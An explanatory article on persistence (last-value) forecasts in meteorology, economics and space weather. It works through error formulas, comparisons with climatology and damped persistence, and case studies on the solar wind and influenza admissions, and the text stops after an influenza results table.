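# Persistence forecasts: why repeating the last value is hard to beat at short horizons, and how to judge forecasts against it

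## What a persistence forecast is

A persistence forecast is the prediction that a quantity will keep its latest observed value. If a thermometer reads 14 °C now, the persistence forecast is 14 °C for the next hour and for this time tomorrow. The American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology defines it as a forecast that future weather will be the same as present weather. Economists and statisticians call the same rule the naive, no-change or random-walk forecast. It requires only the latest observation and no theory. Forecasters mostly use it as a standard for judging other forecasts. Over short horizons, elaborate models often only match it, and some do worse.

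### Origin, horizon and error

The forecast origin is the moment at which someone makes a forecast, with whatever data exist up to then. The horizon is the number of time steps between the origin and the moment forecast (meteorologists say lead time). With y(t) for the value at the origin t, and h for the horizon, the persistence forecast is

forecast of y(t + h) = y(t), for every h.

On a chart, a persistence forecast is a horizontal line extending from the last observation. As Nau explains in *Notes on the random walk model*, the line is flat because the forecaster thinks later values are equally likely to fall above or below the last one, not because the forecaster expects no change.

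The error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares, and its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the same units as the data. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the RMSE exceeds the MAE unless all the errors are the same size (Zarnowitz 1967, *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*).

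Six numbers are enough to work the whole thing by hand:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Forecast from one step before | | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Error | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Forecast from two steps before | | | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| Error | | | 3 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

One step ahead, the sizes of the five errors add up to 6, so the MAE is 6/5 = 1.2. Their squares add up to 10, so the MSE is 10/5 = 2 and the RMSE is about 1.41. Two steps ahead, there are four errors, so the MAE is 9/4 = 2.25, the MSE is 23/4 = 5.75 and the RMSE is about 2.40.

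The row of one-step forecasts is the row of values shifted one place to the right. Nau's *Simple forecasting models* points out that this lag is hard to see on a chart of daily data, so the two curves seem to lie on top of each other. Such a chart doesn't show that a forecast is good, because every persistence forecast produces one.

The choice of origin matters because a persistence forecast uses only the latest value. Zarnowitz compared professional forecasts of US industrial production, for years between 1953 and 1963, with persistence. He first assumed that the latest figure forecasters had at the end of the year was the third quarter's, and found that the professionals' RMSE was 44 to 56 per cent of the RMSE of persistence. But the production index is monthly, and forecasters writing at the end of the year usually had October's figure and sometimes November's. When persistence started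 from November instead, the ratio rose to between 65 and 80 per cent. November slightly favours persistence, since not every forecaster had that figure, but a good part of the professionals' apparent lead had come from starting persistence from old data.

### Autocorrelation, stationary series and random walks

How well persistence does depends on how closely a value resembles the ones shortly before it. Autocorrelation measures the resemblance. It is the correlation of a series with itself h steps earlier:

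ρ(h) = Cov(y(t), y(t − h)) / Var(y(t)).

An autocorrelation near 1 at lag h means that a high reading is usually followed by another high reading h steps later, and a value of 0 means that the two readings have no linear relationship. For the six numbers above, the usual sample estimate is 0.42 at one step and −0.24 at two, but six numbers are too few for a reliable estimate.

In a stationary series the mean, the variance and the autocorrelations do not change over time:

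E[y(t)] = μ and Cov(y(t), y(t − h)) = σ²ρ(h), at every t.

Typically such a series strays from its mean and comes back, as the temperature at one place does around the normal for the date. A random walk has no level to come back to. Each value is the previous one plus a change that nobody could have predicted from the series' past:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + e(t), where the expected value of e(t), given the past, is zero.

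For a random walk, no forecast based on the series' own past has a lower mean squared error (MSE) than the last value, at any horizon. This is why the naive forecast is also called the random-walk forecast, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos note in *Some simple forecasting methods*.

Persistence is also called a random walk forecast, but using it does not assume that the series is a random walk. When the one-step errors in the example are added up, the intermediate values cancel and leave the last value minus the first. That is 14 − 12 = 2, or an average error of 0.4 over five forecasts. Over P forecasts, the average error is always that difference divided by P. In a stationary series the difference cannot keep growing, so the average error soon becomes tiny as P increases. *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research,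 shows that the variance of the average error shrinks like 1/P² for forecasts of this kind, and generally only like 1/P for forecasts from a correctly specified model of the series. Persistence can therefore have less bias than the right model, but its individual errors may still be large. A forecast that is 3 too high one day and 3 too low the next has no bias over the two days.

### Other simple rules

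Several other forecasts are about as simple as persistence, and people sometimes use the word "naive" for all of them. Here is what each gives for the seventh and eighth numbers of the example:

| Rule | Forecast | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | last value | 14 | 14 |
| Same change | last value, plus the last change again at each step | 12 | 10 |
| Drift | last value, plus the average past change at each step | 14.4 | 14.8 |
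| Moving average | mean of the latest three values | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Climatology | long-run average (here, of all six values) | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Seasonal naive, if the cycle is three steps long | value at the same point of the previous cycle | 16 | 16 |

A climatology forecast is the long-run average, taken for the time of year if the data are seasonal. For early December, it could be the mean early-December temperature over the past thirty years, regardless of today's weather. A moving average lies between climatology and persistence. LibreTexts' *Time Series Methods* defines it as the average of the last n values, so n = 1 gives persistence and a very large n gives something close to the long-run average. The seasonal naive forecast is a form of persistence that repeats the value from one full cycle earlier, as when a shop expects this December's sales to equal last December's.

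The drift forecast suits a series that grows. Because the changes cancel as described above, the average past change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, and the forecast extends a straight line through those two points. In Zarnowitz's figures for 1953–63, annual persistence forecasts of US gross national product had an RMSE of $24.6 billion, compared with $19.3 billion for the same-change rule and $15.3 billion for drift. National product rose fairly steadily, so repeating the last level gave forecasts that were repeatedly too low. Industrial production was more erratic, and persistence (10.6 index points) was more accurate than the same-change rule (11.8), which goes wrong at every turning point. Drift was still slightly more accurate than persistence, at 9.9.

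Damped persistence is a variant that forecasts a weighted average of the last value and the long-run average, with the weights chosen to minimize mean squared error (MSE). In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy (1992) notes that meteorologists had shown more than thirty years earlier that this combination is more accurate than either part alone, but that the finding had surprisingly little effect on practice.

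### Repeating a departure from normal

Plain persistence fails badly when the quantity follows a predictable daily or yearly cycle, as sunlight does. Suppose a cloudless sky would deliver 900 watts per square metre at noon and 150 at 6 p.m., and thin cloud cuts the noon reading to 630. The sun is much lower by 6 p.m., so repeating 630 as the forecast for that hour gives more than four times what even a cloudless sky would deliver.

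The remedy is to repeat the part that might plausibly persist. At noon the ground received 630/900 = 70 per cent of clear-sky sunlight. Repeating that share gives 0.7 × 150 = 105 watts per square metre at 6 p.m., which is about right if the cloud stays as it was. With c(t) for clear-sky sunlight, which forecasters can calculate largely from the position of the sun, the rule is

forecast of y(t + h) = c(t + h) × y(t) / c(t).

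It can still miss if the cloud thickens or clears. It also becomes unreliable around sunrise, when c(t) is close to zero and even a small measurement error is large relative to c(t).

For temperature, the same idea uses a difference instead of a ratio. An anomaly is the departure from normal for the date. If today is 4 degrees warmer than normal, anomaly persistence forecasts 4 degrees above the normal for the target date. The normal changes little in a day, so a one-day forecast is nearly the same as repeating today's temperature at the same hour, but a forecast from March to May differs a great deal. Anyone who reports beating "persistence" should therefore say whether they held the reading or its anomaly constant.

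### Persistence with a range

A persistence forecast can also be a probability distribution. The centre stays at the last value, and the spread comes from past changes in the series over the same number of steps as the forecast. In the example, the one-step changes were 1, 2, 1, 0 and −2. Adding each to the last value, 14, gives five equally likely outcomes: 15, 16, 15, 14 and 12. Their average is 14.4 because the series rose by an average of 0.4 per step. The result is a drift forecast unless the forecaster subtracts 0.4 from each outcome to centre the distribution on 14.

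An upper limit for a persistence forecast has to be calculated from past changes rather than past levels. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, suggests taking the fifth-largest of 100 historical observations as a quick estimate of the value that the outcome should stay below 95 per cent of the time. If the observations are past changes, adding the fifth-largest to the last value gives a persistence limit. Using past levels instead would give a climatological limit, which is the same whatever happened today.

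There is also a formula. If the series is a random walk, the variances of successive changes add up, so the spread grows with the square root of the horizon. If the changes are normally distributed as well, an approximate 95 per cent range is

y(t) ± 1.96 × s × √h,

where s is the one-step RMSE. In the example that means 14 ± 2.8 for one step and 14 ± 3.9 for two. The actual two-step errors were bigger than the formula allows for, with an RMSE of 2.40 instead of 2.00, because the rises came one after another. Where there are enough data, measuring the spread separately at each horizon avoids the assumption.

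Chatfield (1998) warns in *Prediction Intervals* that such ranges tend to be too narrow, because models usually forecast new data less accurately than they fit old data. Persistence avoids one cause of this because it has no fitted coefficients. Its ranges can still be too narrow if the past changes used to set them come from a calmer period than the one ahead.

### How it became a yardstick

People have judged forecasts against trivial baselines since at least 1884, when J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Murphy (1996) recounts the episode in *The Finley Affair*. Of Finley's 2,803 forecasts, 96.6 per cent were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2 per cent of the time. Gilbert proposed subtracting the hits expected by chance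 and attributing the remainder to skill. In 1889, H. H. Clayton argued that forecasts have value only to the extent that they improve on well-known facts about the local climate.

Forecasts were thus compared with chance and climatology before they were compared with persistence. Judging from the dates in Murphy's 1992 paper, meteorologists were working out by about 1960 when climatology is more accurate than persistence and when it is less accurate. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, now defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, which is a simple forecast used for comparison. It lists chance, persistence and climatology as the usual choices. A skill score expresses the comparison as a single number.

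Economists came to persistence through an argument about Lawrence Klein's sixteen-equation model of the US economy. In the late 1940s Andrew W. Marshall checked the model against data for 1946 and 1947, and compared its errors with those of two "naive models", persistence and the same-change rule. His test was lenient because an equation failed only if its errors were roughly three times those expected from the naive model. In *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, Christ (1951) revised the model, tried it on 1948 and compared the errors directly. The revised model did worse than persistence on about half the variables, and its average error was, if anything, larger.

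In his published comment on Christ's paper, Milton Friedman explained why the comparison is worth making. An error of a billion dollars is neither large nor small in itself, and a 2 per cent error is poor if the quantity never changes by more than 3 per cent. The purpose of the naive models was "to set the zero point, as it were, on the yardstick", and Friedman did not think anyone should forecast with them. He also granted that one year is weak evidence. Klein complained in the same volume that Christ's data for 1946 and 1947 contained a gross error.

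Christ had also defended the model by arguing that even if it only tied with persistence, it might still predict the effects of a new policy, which persistence could not. Friedman answered that persistence does make a prediction about policy, which is that it will have no effect. He allowed that a model that cannot beat "no change" from one year to the next might do better on policy, but said its builders would first have to produce some evidence of that.

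## How the error of persistence grows with the horizon, and how much room that leaves

For a stationary series, the variance σ² and the autocorrelation ρ(h) determine how large the error of persistence is at each horizon h. They also limit how much a forecast can improve on persistence by making better use of the last value. At short horizons that limit is often only a few per cent.

### Three errors from one autocorrelation

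At horizon h, persistence misses by the change in the series, y(t + h) − y(t). In a stationary series the average change is zero, so the mean squared error (MSE) is the variance of the change. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which gives

MSE of persistence = σ² + σ² − 2σ²ρ(h) = 2σ²(1 − ρ(h)).

Climatology always forecasts the mean, μ, and misses by y(t + h) − μ. The average square of that is the variance itself, at every horizon:

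MSE of climatology = σ².

Between the two lies a forecast that keeps a fraction a of the last value's departure from the mean, μ + a(y(t) − μ). With a = 1 it is persistence, and with a = 0 it is climatology. Its MSE is

σ²(1 − 2aρ(h) + a²) = σ²(1 − ρ(h)²) + σ²(a − ρ(h))².

Only the last term depends on a, and it disappears when a = ρ(h). The best fraction to keep is therefore the autocorrelation itself, and that choice gives damped persistence:

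forecast of y(t + h) = ρ(h) × y(t) + (1 − ρ(h)) × μ,

MSE of damped persistence = σ²(1 − ρ(h)²).

If today is 4 degrees warmer than normal and the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon is 0.6, damped persistence forecasts 2.4 degrees above normal. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, obtain the same formula and call it by the meteorologists' name, CLIPER, from "climatology" and "persistence". Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, describe it as persistence after a linear recalibration. The autocorrelation ρ(h) is also the correlation between the persistence forecast and the outcome, and damping reduces the forecast's departures from normal to the size that this correlation justifies.

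The term σ²(a − ρ(h))² is the error added by keeping the wrong fraction. It is σ²(1 − ρ(h))² for persistence and σ²ρ(h)² for climatology. The two are equal at ρ(h) = 0.5, so persistence beats climatology only when the autocorrelation is above 0.5. This is why *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019) treats the autocorrelation at the chosen horizon as the main guide to which simple forecast to use. A weaker autocorrelation is still useful. At 0.4, repeating the last value gives an MSE of 1.2σ², which is worse than forecasting the mean, but damping it gives 0.84σ².

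Once ρ(h) has fallen to zero, persistence has an MSE of 2σ², because the outcome and the last value are uncorrelated and their variances add. Its root mean squared error (RMSE) therefore levels off at √2 times that of climatology, as *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) points out. According to the paper, the error of its own weather model should level off at the same value, provided the model has a realistic climate. Such a model still produces warm and cold spells of the right size long after it can no longer predict their timing, so its forecasts end up no more accurate than persistence.

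Persistence can do worse than climatology when the last value is too old, as it does for dissolved nitrogen in coastal water. *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT* (2026) compares the two rules on 22,736 pairs of consecutive readings from 425 stations. Climatology, calculated for the time of year, had a mean absolute error (MAE) 26 to 36 per cent lower than that of persistence, whatever the gap between readings. For gaps of 105 to 135 days, its MAE was 57 micrograms per litre, compared with 86 for persistence, a margin of 33 per cent. If the last reading were uninformative and the values normally distributed, the margin would be 29 per cent (1 − 1/√2). A seasonal cycle could account for the difference, because a reading from four months earlier comes from another season.

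### The most that the last value can yield

Damped persistence has the lowest MSE of any linear forecast that uses only the last value. Its advantage over persistence is therefore a ceiling for all such forecasts. As a share of persistence's MSE, the ceiling is

1 − σ²(1 − ρ(h)²) / (2σ²(1 − ρ(h))) = 1 − (1 + ρ(h))/2 = (1 − ρ(h))/2.

With an autocorrelation of 0.95, a forecaster can remove at most 2.5 per cent of the MSE of persistence, or about 1.3 per cent of its RMSE. At 0.5 the limit on the MSE reduction is 25 per cent, and it approaches 50 per cent as the autocorrelation falls to zero. It exceeds 50 per cent if the autocorrelation is negative, because a high value then tends to precede a low one, and repeating the last value tends to put the forecast on the wrong side of the mean.

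A first-order autoregression is a convenient series to try this on. Each value is a fixed fraction of the one before plus a random shock:

y(t) = 0.95 × y(t − 1) + e(t).

The mean is zero, and shocks with a variance of 0.0975 give the series a variance of 1. A departure from the mean shrinks by 5 per cent at each step unless new shocks renew it, so ρ(h) = 0.95^h. The three formulas then give these mean squared errors:

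| Horizon | ρ(h) | Persistence | Climatology | Damped persistence | Ceiling on the gain over persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.0975 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.452 | 1 | 0.401 | 11.3% |
| 13 | 0.513 | 0.973 | 1 | 0.736 | 24.3% |
| 14 | 0.488 | 1.025 | 1 | 0.762 | 25.6% |
| 30 | 0.215 | 1.571 | 1 | 0.954 | 39.3% |
| 60 | 0.046 | 1.908 | 1 | 0.998 | 47.7% |

One step ahead, persistence has an error of 0.100, and a forecaster who knows the equation exactly has an error of 0.0975, which is 2.5 per cent lower. Nearly all of both errors comes from the shock e(t + 1), which can't be predicted from the past. In practice the forecaster must estimate the mean and the 0.95 from data, and errors in those estimates can easily cancel the 2.5 per cent advantage.

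At horizon 14, climatology, which always forecasts the mean, becomes more accurate than persistence. By horizon 60 the best forecast removes almost half of persistence's error, but its MSE is only 0.2 per cent lower than climatology's. Almost all of the gain at long horizons therefore comes from forecasting the mean instead of the last value, which requires no model.

For this series, damped persistence is also the best forecast possible from the whole past record. Each value depends on the past only through the one before it, so older values add nothing once the latest is known. Voyant, Notton and colleagues give a quick check for this property, which is whether the autocorrelation at twice the horizon equals the square of the autocorrelation at the horizon, ρ(2h) = ρ(h)². Exponential decay like 0.95^h satisfies this equation. If a series doesn't, an older value can improve the forecast.

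The ceiling also assumes a linear forecast. If the values are jointly normal, no nonlinear forecast from the last value does better. But a series can have zero autocorrelation even when each value is determined exactly by the one before. For example, the rule y(t + 1) = 4y(t)(1 − y(t)) produces erratic numbers between 0 and 1. The linear ceiling for that series is 50 per cent, but anyone who knows the rule can forecast one step ahead without error.

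### Two meanings of "degrades"

People often say that persistence degrades with the horizon. They may mean that its errors grow or that other forecasts start to beat it. For a random walk, the errors grow with the horizon, but other forecasts don't start to beat persistence.

On a random walk the variances of successive changes add up, so if each change has variance s², the error at horizon h is

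MSE of persistence on a random walk = h × s².

For a random walk, the error of persistence grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, yet the last value remains the best forecast from the series' own past. Damping the forecast would not help, because a random walk has no mean to shrink towards. The variance of the series also keeps growing, so the formulas with σ² and ρ(h) do not apply.

Suppose persistence has the same one-step MSE, 0.100, on a random walk as on the autoregression. At horizon 14 its MSE is 1.4 on the random walk and 1.02 on the autoregression, and at horizon 60 it is 6.0 and 1.91. Persistence is much less accurate on the random walk, but it is still the best forecast available there. On the autoregression its MSE levels off near 2, which is close to twice the MSE of forecasting the mean.

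Persistence errors that rise with the horizon are therefore not evidence that a model could do better. That evidence has to come from the shape of the rise or, more directly, from a comparison with another forecast. One step ahead, the best forecast for the autoregression gains only 2.5 per cent over persistence, which takes a lot of data to distinguish from no gain. Thirty steps ahead, it gains 39 per cent. The best forecast for the random walk gains nothing at either horizon.

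### Smooth series

For a random walk, doubling the horizon doubles the MSE. For the autoregression it does slightly less than that at first, from 0.100 at one step to 0.195 at two. Some series behave differently because their changes carry on in the same direction for a while. The temperature of a large lake or the height of a tide moves smoothly, so over a short horizon the change is roughly the current rate of change multiplied by the time elapsed:

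y(t + h) − y(t) ≈ h × (rate of change at t).

Squaring and averaging gives

MSE of persistence ≈ h² × (mean squared rate of change).

For a smooth series, doubling the horizon quadruples the MSE, so persistence is extremely accurate at very short horizons and then deteriorates quickly. In the six-number example of the previous section, the MSE rose from 2 at one step to 5.75 at two, a factor of 2.9. That falls between the factor of 2 for a random walk and 4 for a smooth series, but six numbers are too few to tell which kind of series this is.

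A sine wave that repeats every 24 steps is the extreme case. If its starting point in the cycle is random, its autocorrelation is ρ(h) = cos(15° × h). The MSE of persistence is 0.07σ² at one step and 0.27σ² at two. At four steps the autocorrelation is 0.5 and persistence ties with climatology. At twelve steps, or half a cycle, every high has become a low and the MSE reaches 4σ², twice what it would be if the last value were uncorrelated with the value being forecast.

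The ceiling is badly misleading for such a series. At one step the autocorrelation is 0.966, so a forecast from the last value alone can improve on persistence by only 1.7 per cent. But the last two values show which way the wave is moving, and the forecast 1.93 × y(t) − y(t − 1) has no error apart from rounding. Here y is measured from its mean, and 1.93 is the rounded value of 2cos(15°).

Most smooth series are less regular than that. Suppose the autocorrelation is 0.9 at one step and 0.7 at two. These values fail the check described above, since 0.9² is 0.81, not 0.7. The best linear forecast from the last two values keeps 84 per cent of the last departure from the mean and adds 58 per cent of the last change. Its MSE is 0.126σ², compared with 0.190σ² for damped persistence and 0.200σ² for persistence. Using the direction of movement raises the possible gain over persistence from 5 to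 37 per cent.

*North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model* applies this idea to the slow overturning of Atlantic water, which it treats as a damped oscillation. The best forecast for such an oscillation, which the paper calls damped harmonic persistence, uses both the current value and its rate of change. It can predict that a departure from the mean will grow before it fades, whereas ordinary damped persistence always shrinks the departure. The MSE of the damped harmonic forecast reaches half the climatological variance after 7.2 years and three quarters after 9.7 years.

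A steady trend also adds a term to the MSE that grows with the square of the horizon. If a random walk rises by an average of b per step, persistence falls short by b × h on average, and its MSE becomes h × s² + h² × b². The trend term is small at first and overtakes the random one at h = s²/b². The drift forecast is meant to remove the trend term, and largely did so for national product in Zarnowitz's figures.

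### The solar wind: when an old value beats a newer one

The formulas also hold when the autocorrelation falls and then rises again. The error of persistence then rises and later falls, so an old value can be a better forecast than a recent one. The solar wind, a stream of charged particles from the Sun, is a good test of this. Its fast streams come from coronal holes, regions of the Sun's outer atmosphere that can last for months. The Sun turns once in about 27 days as seen from Earth, so a long-lived hole sends its stream past Earth again a rotation later.

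*A 27 day persistence model of near-Earth solar wind conditions* (Owens, Challen and colleagues, 2013) uses hourly measurements from 1963 to 2012. The autocorrelation of the wind's speed peaks near 27 days, about one rotation of the Sun, with weaker peaks after two and three rotations. The model repeats the speed from 27 days earlier, so it is a seasonal naive forecast whose cycle is one rotation. Its MSE is given by the same formula, 2σ²(1 − ρ), with ρ taken at 27 days.

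*Verification of high-speed solar wind stream forecasts using operational solar wind models*, by Reiss, Temmer and colleagues (2016), provides the numbers for a check. They tested persistence at three lags on data from 2011 to 2014, when the solar wind speed had a standard deviation of 84.4 kilometres per second. They also tested two working models, one that estimates the speed from the area of coronal holes in images of the Sun and another, known as WSA, that estimates it from maps of the Sun's magnetic field.

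| Forecast | Correlation with the outcome | RMSE found (km/s) | RMSE from the formula (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 4 days earlier | 0.08 | 114.4 | 114.5 |
| Speed 5 days earlier | 0.05 | 116.3 | 116.3 |
| Speed 27 days earlier | 0.28 | 100.4 | 101.3 |
| Coronal-hole model | 0.31 | 108.2 | |
| WSA model | 0.35 | 99.5 | |
| Constant average speed | | | 84.4 |

The first three rows match closely partly because the formula must hold when the earlier and later readings have the same mean and spread, so the match mainly confirms that they did. The ranking is more informative. For a forecast four days ahead, repeating the speed from 27 days before the target date was more accurate than repeating the latest speed. It was also as accurate as the WSA model, and the value was available weeks in advance.

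All five forecasts had a larger RMSE than the constant average would have had. For the three persistence forecasts, this follows from the 0.5 rule, since 0.28 is well below 0.5. The comparison unfairly favors the average, because nobody in 2011 knew the average for the next four years. A constant forecast would also have given no warning of fast streams, while the 27-day forecast caught 97 of the 158 episodes of enhanced speed that Reiss and colleagues counted, with 81 false alarms. The 0.5 rule is about squared error, so a forecaster with another purpose may reasonably prefer a forecast with a larger RMSE.

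The four years that Reiss and colleagues studied led up to a maximum of the sunspot cycle and included it, when coronal holes change quickly. Over the longer record of Owens and colleagues, 27-day persistence did better. They measured it against speeds drawn at random from the historical distribution. Random speeds have no correlation with the outcome, so their MSE is about 2σ², and the share of it that persistence removes is

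1 − 2σ²(1 − ρ) / 2σ² = ρ.

Their score is therefore roughly the autocorrelation at 27 days. It was 48 per cent overall, 58 per cent when there were few sunspots and 40 per cent when there were many. By the 0.5 rule, repeating the speed from one rotation earlier is more accurate than forecasting the average speed when the Sun is quiet, and less accurate when it is active. This is approximate because the random speeds came from all years together and the spread of speeds varies over the solar cycle.

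Sargent (2021), in *A Revised 27-day Recurrence Index*, found a similar pattern in a much longer record of magnetic disturbances on Earth. Every sunspot cycle in the past 150 years has had a period of stable solar wind towards its end. A single autocorrelation for all years therefore averages periods when the forecast works well with periods when it hardly works.

A forecaster can also combine the latest value with the one from the previous cycle. Voyant, Banes and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes*, derive the weights that minimize the MSE. For a cycle of T steps and a stationary series, the weight on the latest value is

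w = (1 + ρ(h) − ρ(T) − ρ(T − h)) / (2(1 − ρ(T − h))),

and the value from the previous cycle gets the rest. For the solar wind four days ahead, the correlations in the table are 0.08 for the latest speed and 0.28 for the speed one rotation before the target date. If readings 23 days apart are uncorrelated, w is 0.4. The blend has an MSE of 1.12σ², compared with 1.84σ² for the latest value and 1.44σ² for the older one. That is a large improvement, and still worse than the mean. The weights add up to 1, so the blend can't shrink towards the average when both values are poor guides. Allowing it to do so brings the MSE down to about 0.92σ².

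### Information beyond the last value

The ceiling (1 − ρ(h))/2 says nothing about a model that has other information. Mayer and Yang give the more general result. If a forecast has correlation r with the outcome, a linear recalibration can bring its MSE down to σ²(1 − r²). Its possible gain over persistence is then

1 − (1 − r²) / (2(1 − ρ(h))).

This equals the ceiling when r = ρ(h) and exceeds it when r is larger. When the autocorrelation is high, a small improvement in correlation greatly increases the possible gain over persistence. Suppose a river's level has an autocorrelation of 0.95 from one hour to the next. The latest reading does not yet reflect rain that has just fallen upstream, but a model with data from rain gauges can allow for it. If the rainfall data raise the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.95 to 0.97, the possible gain increases from 2.5 to 41 per cent.

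For the solar wind, other spacecraft can serve as neighbouring stations. A spacecraft that trails Earth in its orbit meets a rotating stream before Earth does, so its readings are more recent than Earth's own from the previous rotation. For 2008 to 2012, *Coronal hole evolution from multi-viewpoint data* (2018) reports an RMSE of about 80 kilometres per second for forecasts based on readings from the STEREO spacecraft, compared with 88 for 27-day persistence, a reduction of about 17 per cent in MSE.

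Milošić, Temmer and colleagues (2026), in *P2D*, combined readings from several spacecraft into a map of the solar wind and read off the speed at Earth. When a spacecraft was in a favourable position behind Earth, their forecast's MAE was roughly 35 per cent lower than that of 27-day persistence. After one of the two STEREO spacecraft overtook Earth in August 2023, its readings had to be carried forward for almost a full solar rotation instead of a short interval, and the error rose sharply.

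In their main comparison, which covers May 2012 to May 2017, 27-day persistence had a correlation of 0.45 with the outcome, so the ceiling was 27.5 per cent. P2D removed 22 per cent of persistence's MSE, so shrinking the 27-day-old speed towards the average would have done better, without any extra spacecraft. P2D did contain extra information, since its correlation was 0.51, and with recalibration it could have removed about 33 per cent.

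A machine-learning model in the same comparison, AmbSoWi-ML, removed 35 per cent, more than the ceiling allows for a linear forecast from the 27-day-old speed alone. The model must have used other information or a nonlinear rule, unless the difference arose because its forecasts were about three and a half hours apart and those of 27-day persistence were hourly. The test gave P2D every reading up to the moment it was estimating, while 27-day persistence used nothing from the latest rotation. At longer horizons, fewer spacecraft can contribute to P2D, and at 27 days it becomes 27-day persistence.

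No amount of information can remove all the error from forecasts of a system like the atmosphere, because small uncertainties grow. In *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimate how much sunlight forecasts could improve by setting upper and lower limits on their error. The upper limit is the error of damped persistence. For the lower limit, they measure how fast two forecasts from the same weather model drift apart when they start from slightly different conditions. Even a perfect model's forecasts would drift apart in this way, because nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly. The weather model is imperfect too, so the lower limit is an estimate.

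## Why a model that knows more can still lose

A model that can reproduce persistence should never do worse than persistence. A first-order autoregression, for example, forecasts

μ + φ × (y(t) − μ),

which is persistence if φ, the fraction of the last departure from the mean μ that the forecast keeps, is 1. Least squares picks the μ and φ with the lowest mean squared error (MSE) on past data, and φ = 1 is among the candidates, so the fitted model cannot lose on those data.

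A model that uses more information than persistence can still lose to it on new data. There may have been too few observations to estimate the model's coefficients well, or the series may have changed since the model was fitted. The forecast may start from something other than the latest value, or the model may have been trained for a goal other than accuracy at the horizon in question.

### Too few observations

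Suppose the series really is a first-order autoregression, and its random shocks have variance s². A forecaster who knew μ and φ would have a one-step MSE of s², because only the shock would be left. The MSE of persistence, 2σ²(1 − φ), works out as 2s²/(1 + φ) for this series, so its excess over s², as a share of s², is

2/(1 + φ) − 1 = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

At φ = 0.95 that is 2.6 per cent, the same small gap that limited the achievable skill in the previous section.

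A real forecaster has to estimate the coefficients, and that adds error too. Take the simplest case, in which the mean is known and only φ is uncertain. With T observations, the least-squares estimate of φ has a variance of about s²/(Tσ²). The forecast multiplies the error in φ by the last departure from the mean, whose average square is σ². The added MSE is therefore

s²/(Tσ²) × σ² = s²/T.

Each further coefficient adds about the same amount, so estimating p coefficients costs about p/T of the noise variance. The model and persistence break even when p/T equals (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), or

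T = p × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

| φ | Excess MSE of persistence | Break-even T, 2 coefficients | Break-even T, 10 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 6 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 11.1% | 18 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 78 | 390 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 398 | 1,990 |

At φ = 0.95, persistence is more accurate on average than a model whose μ and φ are estimated from fewer than about 78 observations. A model with ten coefficients, eight of them unnecessary, needs about 390 observations to match persistence. At φ = 0.99, even the two-coefficient model needs about 33 years of monthly data.

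These numbers are approximate, and least accurate where persistence is strongest. Chan, Ing and Zhang (2019), in *Nearly Unstable Processes*, find that estimating two coefficients adds 2s²/T to the expected squared forecast error for a stationary series, in line with the rule, but 4s²/T for a random walk that drifts upwards. Between these cases, the added error can fall to s²/T in their model, where every shock is positive.

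*Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root* (Hansen, 2010) compared the drift forecast with an autoregression that includes a trend. The autoregression has two more coefficients, so the simple rule would again give 78 observations at φ = 0.95. That is probably too low, because Hansen's error curves cross at T(1 − φ) = 8.5, or about 170 observations. He measured average error over the sample used for fitting, but the curves for new forecasts look similar.

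Medel and Pincheira (2016), in *Forecasting with a Random Walk*, found the same effect in simulations of stationary series with high autocorrelation. Persistence could beat a model of exactly the right form when the model's coefficients had to be estimated from data.

A longer horizon doesn't remove the problem, because errors in the coefficients also matter more further ahead. Ten steps ahead, the same kind of calculation gives a break-even point of about 63 observations for two coefficients, not much below 78. Turner (2004) worked out how the break-even point depends on the horizon when φ is close to 1, and used the results to help forecasters choose between the two forecasts (*Local to unity, long-horizon forecasting thresholds for model selection in the AR(1)*).

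### Influenza with and without extra data

In *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* (2025), Meyer, Lu and colleagues forecast weekly hospital admissions for influenza in the United States. Their usable nationwide records began only in July 2021, so they estimated admissions for ten earlier seasons from data on doctor visits for flu-like illness. They did this with a single linear equation, fitted in nine states that had both kinds of data.

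They then fitted ARIMA models with and without the added seasons. ARIMA models extend autoregressions by allowing for recent forecast errors and by working on changes where that fits better. The family includes the random walk, so the models could have reproduced persistence. The table gives their root mean squared error (RMSE) divided by that of persistence:

| Season and data | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
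|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, without added data | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 1.78 |
| 2022–23, with added data | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 2023–24, without added data | 1.29 | 1.58 | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| 2023–24, with added data | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

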